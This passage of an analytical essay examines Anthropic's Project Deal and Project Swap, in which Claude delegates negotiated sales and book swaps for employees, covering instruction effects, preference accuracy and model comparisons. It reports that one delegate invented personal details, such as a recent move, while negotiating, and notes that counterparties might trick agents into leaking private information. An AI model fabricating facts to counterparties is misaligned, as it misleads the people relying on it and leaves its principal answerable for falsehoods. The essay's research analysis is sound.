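The fairness ratings don't help much either. Participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus delegates' deals and 4.06 for Haiku delegates' deals. If one end of the scale meant unfair to the buyer and the other unfair to the seller, these averages could hide a difference. An Opus delegate that charged too much as a seller and paid too little as a buyer would move the ratings in opposite directions, and its average would stay near 4.

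### Telling a delegate to haggle hard

The interviews also covered how people wanted their delegate to negotiate. One participant didn't want to seem like a haggler among coworkers, while another wanted the delegate to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

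Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item. Their higher asking prices, which they had named in their interviews and which averaged about $26 more, explained nearly all of the difference. To adjust for asking prices, Anthropic looked at where the final price fell between the asking price and the lowest price the seller would take. If a seller asks $40, would accept $20 and gets $30, the delegate has captured half of that range. By this measure, the advantage of aggressive instructions shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid.

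The delegates did act on their instructions. One participant asked for a delegate that would "talk in the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and the delegate did so in every listing and negotiation.

Anthropic says that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. The estimates for buyers are too uncertain to establish this. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than others, but the p-value of 0.778 implies a range from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers more than the $2.45 that Opus saved them. People also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for hard bargaining may have differed in other ways, as their asking prices suggest. Anthropic notes some tension between its finding and work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that how people prompt their agents affects the results.

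The asking prices may be more informative. In Cosentino and colleagues' simulated car sales, the final price depended mostly on the first price proposed. If people's agents behave the same way, the price a principal names in the interview will help them more than any description of a bargaining style. However, *Project Deal* didn't vary the asking prices at random, so people who asked for more may simply have owned better things.

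### What the interviews missed

The employee bought a second copy of his own snowboard in the real run, in which every delegate used the stronger model. The purchase counts as a completed deal, so a delegate can do well on that measure by buying things its principal has no use for.

The mistake resembles the error of using an additive utility function when issues interact. Asking people what they own would have prevented this purchase, but asking about every other way one thing changes the value of another would be harder, especially in a short interview.

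Some instructions contained no preferences for the delegate to represent accurately. One participant told her delegate that it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it bought nineteen ping-pong balls for $3.

A more worrying gap appeared when one delegate offered a free day with its principal's dog. During a long exchange with another delegate, Claude invented personal details. In one message, it said it had replied late because life had been busy since a move to a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a person chatting online. The two employees and the dog went on the outing anyway, so no harm came of it. But an invented move would be a serious problem in a negotiation over a flat, because the counterparty might rely on it and the principal would have to explain that it wasn't true.

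Despite all this, participants were broadly satisfied with how their delegates represented them. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

### Ten books and a five-minute chat

*Project Swap* had a direct measure of how well each delegate knew its principal, which *Project Deal* lacked. Employees in six Anthropic offices each brought a book they wanted to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and sent a delegate to an open trading floor to find them a summer read. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news article, puts the number of participants at 201.

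Each participant also ranked ten books, which make 45 pairs. The delegates' rankings agreed with their principals' on 61% of those pairs, or about 27. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

For any one person, the result is hard to distinguish from guessing, since about a quarter of random rankings of ten books would get at least 27 of the 45 pairs right. But over many people, guesses would average half the pairs right, so an average of 61% over roughly 200 people is very unlikely to be luck. The delegates' rankings did reflect their principals' tastes to some extent across the group, though an individual participant couldn't have been confident that their own delegate's ranking did.

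Suppose the principal and the delegate each give the ten books scores that follow a bell curve, and the two sets of scores are correlated just enough to agree on 61% of pairs. The delegate's favourite would then be, on average, the principal's fourth favourite, while a book picked at random would average between fifth and sixth. The chat therefore improves the choice by about one and a half places, out of a possible four and a half.

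A delegate can't realistically score 100%, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. If readers are as inconsistent about novels as people were in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, even a delegate that understood its reader perfectly would score well below that.

Chance may also be too low a standard. As with the digital twins, the fairer comparison is with the same model given no information about the person. That model might already beat chance by ranking the most popular books first.

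### Missing information or bad trading

Anthropic reports that the delegates traded well once trading began. The market fell short mainly because the delegates didn't know enough about the participants.

Suppose that in the earlier three-way trade between Ann, Ben and Dan, Ben's delegate wrongly ranks the biography Ben brought above the dictionary. This is the only mistake in any delegate's ranking. Ben's delegate keeps the biography, the trade fails, and everyone goes home with the book they brought. The result is the same if all the delegates know their principals' rankings but can trade only in pairs.

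An experimenter who has the principals' true rankings can tell these cases apart. The experimenter first finds the best distribution of the books according to the true rankings, for instance with top trading cycles, then finds the best distribution according to the delegates' rankings and scores both by the true ones. The difference between the two scores is the loss from missing information. If the delegates' actual trades score lower still, the further drop is the loss from bad trading. A ranking from each participant is therefore valuable in a market like *Project Swap*, even though ten books are too few to describe anyone's taste.

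The loss can't always be divided between its causes. If Ben's delegate is wrong about his preferences and the delegates can trade only in pairs, correcting either problem alone achieves nothing, but correcting both moves three people up one place each. Whichever problem the experimenter corrects second then appears to account for the whole loss.

The example also shows that a delegate's ignorance can hurt people other than its principal. Ann and Dan lose their trades because Ben's delegate misunderstood Ben. In *Project Deal*, a bad purchase mostly hurt the buyer, and the seller would even benefit from it. When people can trade only through swaps, everyone has a reason to care whether the other delegates had good interviews.

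If information is the main problem, a longer interview may help more than a better negotiator. Five minutes is very little time, and the participants were choosing something they could describe easily. Even a slightly closer match between the rankings may be worth the extra questions, as it was in Soumalias and colleagues' simulated course assignment.

### Ruthless and considerate delegates

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. This was possible because the same interview can brief a new delegate for each run, whereas people would remember the earlier rounds.

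According to Colliander, half of the delegates had instructions to be ruthless. The other half were also supposed to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless ones scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from Haiku to the more powerful Opus raised the score by about 0.12, six times as much. If the scale ran from a person's least favourite of ten books to their favourite in equal steps, 0.02 would be less than a fifth of a step and 0.12 about one step.

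This is better evidence for the finding on instructions in *Project Deal*. The experimenters chose the instructions, so the ruthless delegates didn't simply belong to people who asked higher prices. Dozens of re-runs also reduce the influence of lucky trades, which four runs can't do. But they add no new participants, so an oddity in these employees' tastes or interviews would appear in every re-run.

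The result still covers only two sets of instructions, in a market with little to bargain over, because a delegate that gets its principal a good book has no price left to push down. Colliander also cites the MIT Sloan School of Management on a study of AI negotiations by Michelle Vaccaro, in which warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. Whether ruthlessness helps therefore seems to depend on what the agents are negotiating about, and the *Project Swap* result is too small to recommend ruthlessness.

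The comparison between models is also consistent with the finding about missing information. A more capable model can both make better use of the same five-minute chat and bargain better. An improvement of 0.12 can be much larger than the effect of the instructions and still leave most of the shortfall.

### Trading with colleagues

Everyone in both markets worked for the company that made the delegates and had volunteered for *Project Deal*. They probably knew better than most people how to brief a language model, so their interviews may have been unusually informative. They may also have been unusually forgiving when Claude bought the wrong thing, which makes the 46% who would pay for the service a poor guide to demand elsewhere.

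Mistakes also did little harm. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic supplied the money and people listed things they wanted to get rid of. In *Project Swap*, people offered books they were ready to give away. When a principal is glad to be rid of an item, almost any deal beats no deal, so the delegate hardly needs to know the walk-away point. A delegate selling a home or negotiating a salary would need to know it precisely, and these markets provide little evidence that a ten-minute interview could establish it.

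The counterparties were friendly as well. Participants would see each other in the office afterwards, and Anthropic says it didn't make the *Project Deal* market especially competitive or adversarial. It warns that companies might design their offers to attract AI agents rather than to serve the people behind them. They might also trick agents into revealing private information or taking actions their principals don't want. Such a counterparty could easily exploit the delegate that announced its $100 budget. The measured gap between Opus and Haiku could therefore understate the gap in an adversarial market, because a weak delegate loses more when someone is trying to exploit it.

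The *Project Swap* report, as Colliander describes it, compares delegates with human representatives. American stockbrokers must look for the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The report suggests that AI agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

A ranking of ten books would be too short for that test, because a quarter of random rankings get at least 27 pairs right, so a delegate that had learned nothing could pass. The list would need about 30 books before fewer than one random ranking in twenty reached 61%, but the workers who had to rank 50 tasks for Rusak and colleagues left much of the list unsorted. Certifying a model by its average over many clients, as *Project Swap* did, would be more practical. Each principal could then check the few choices that matter most to them before the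 delegate starts to trade.
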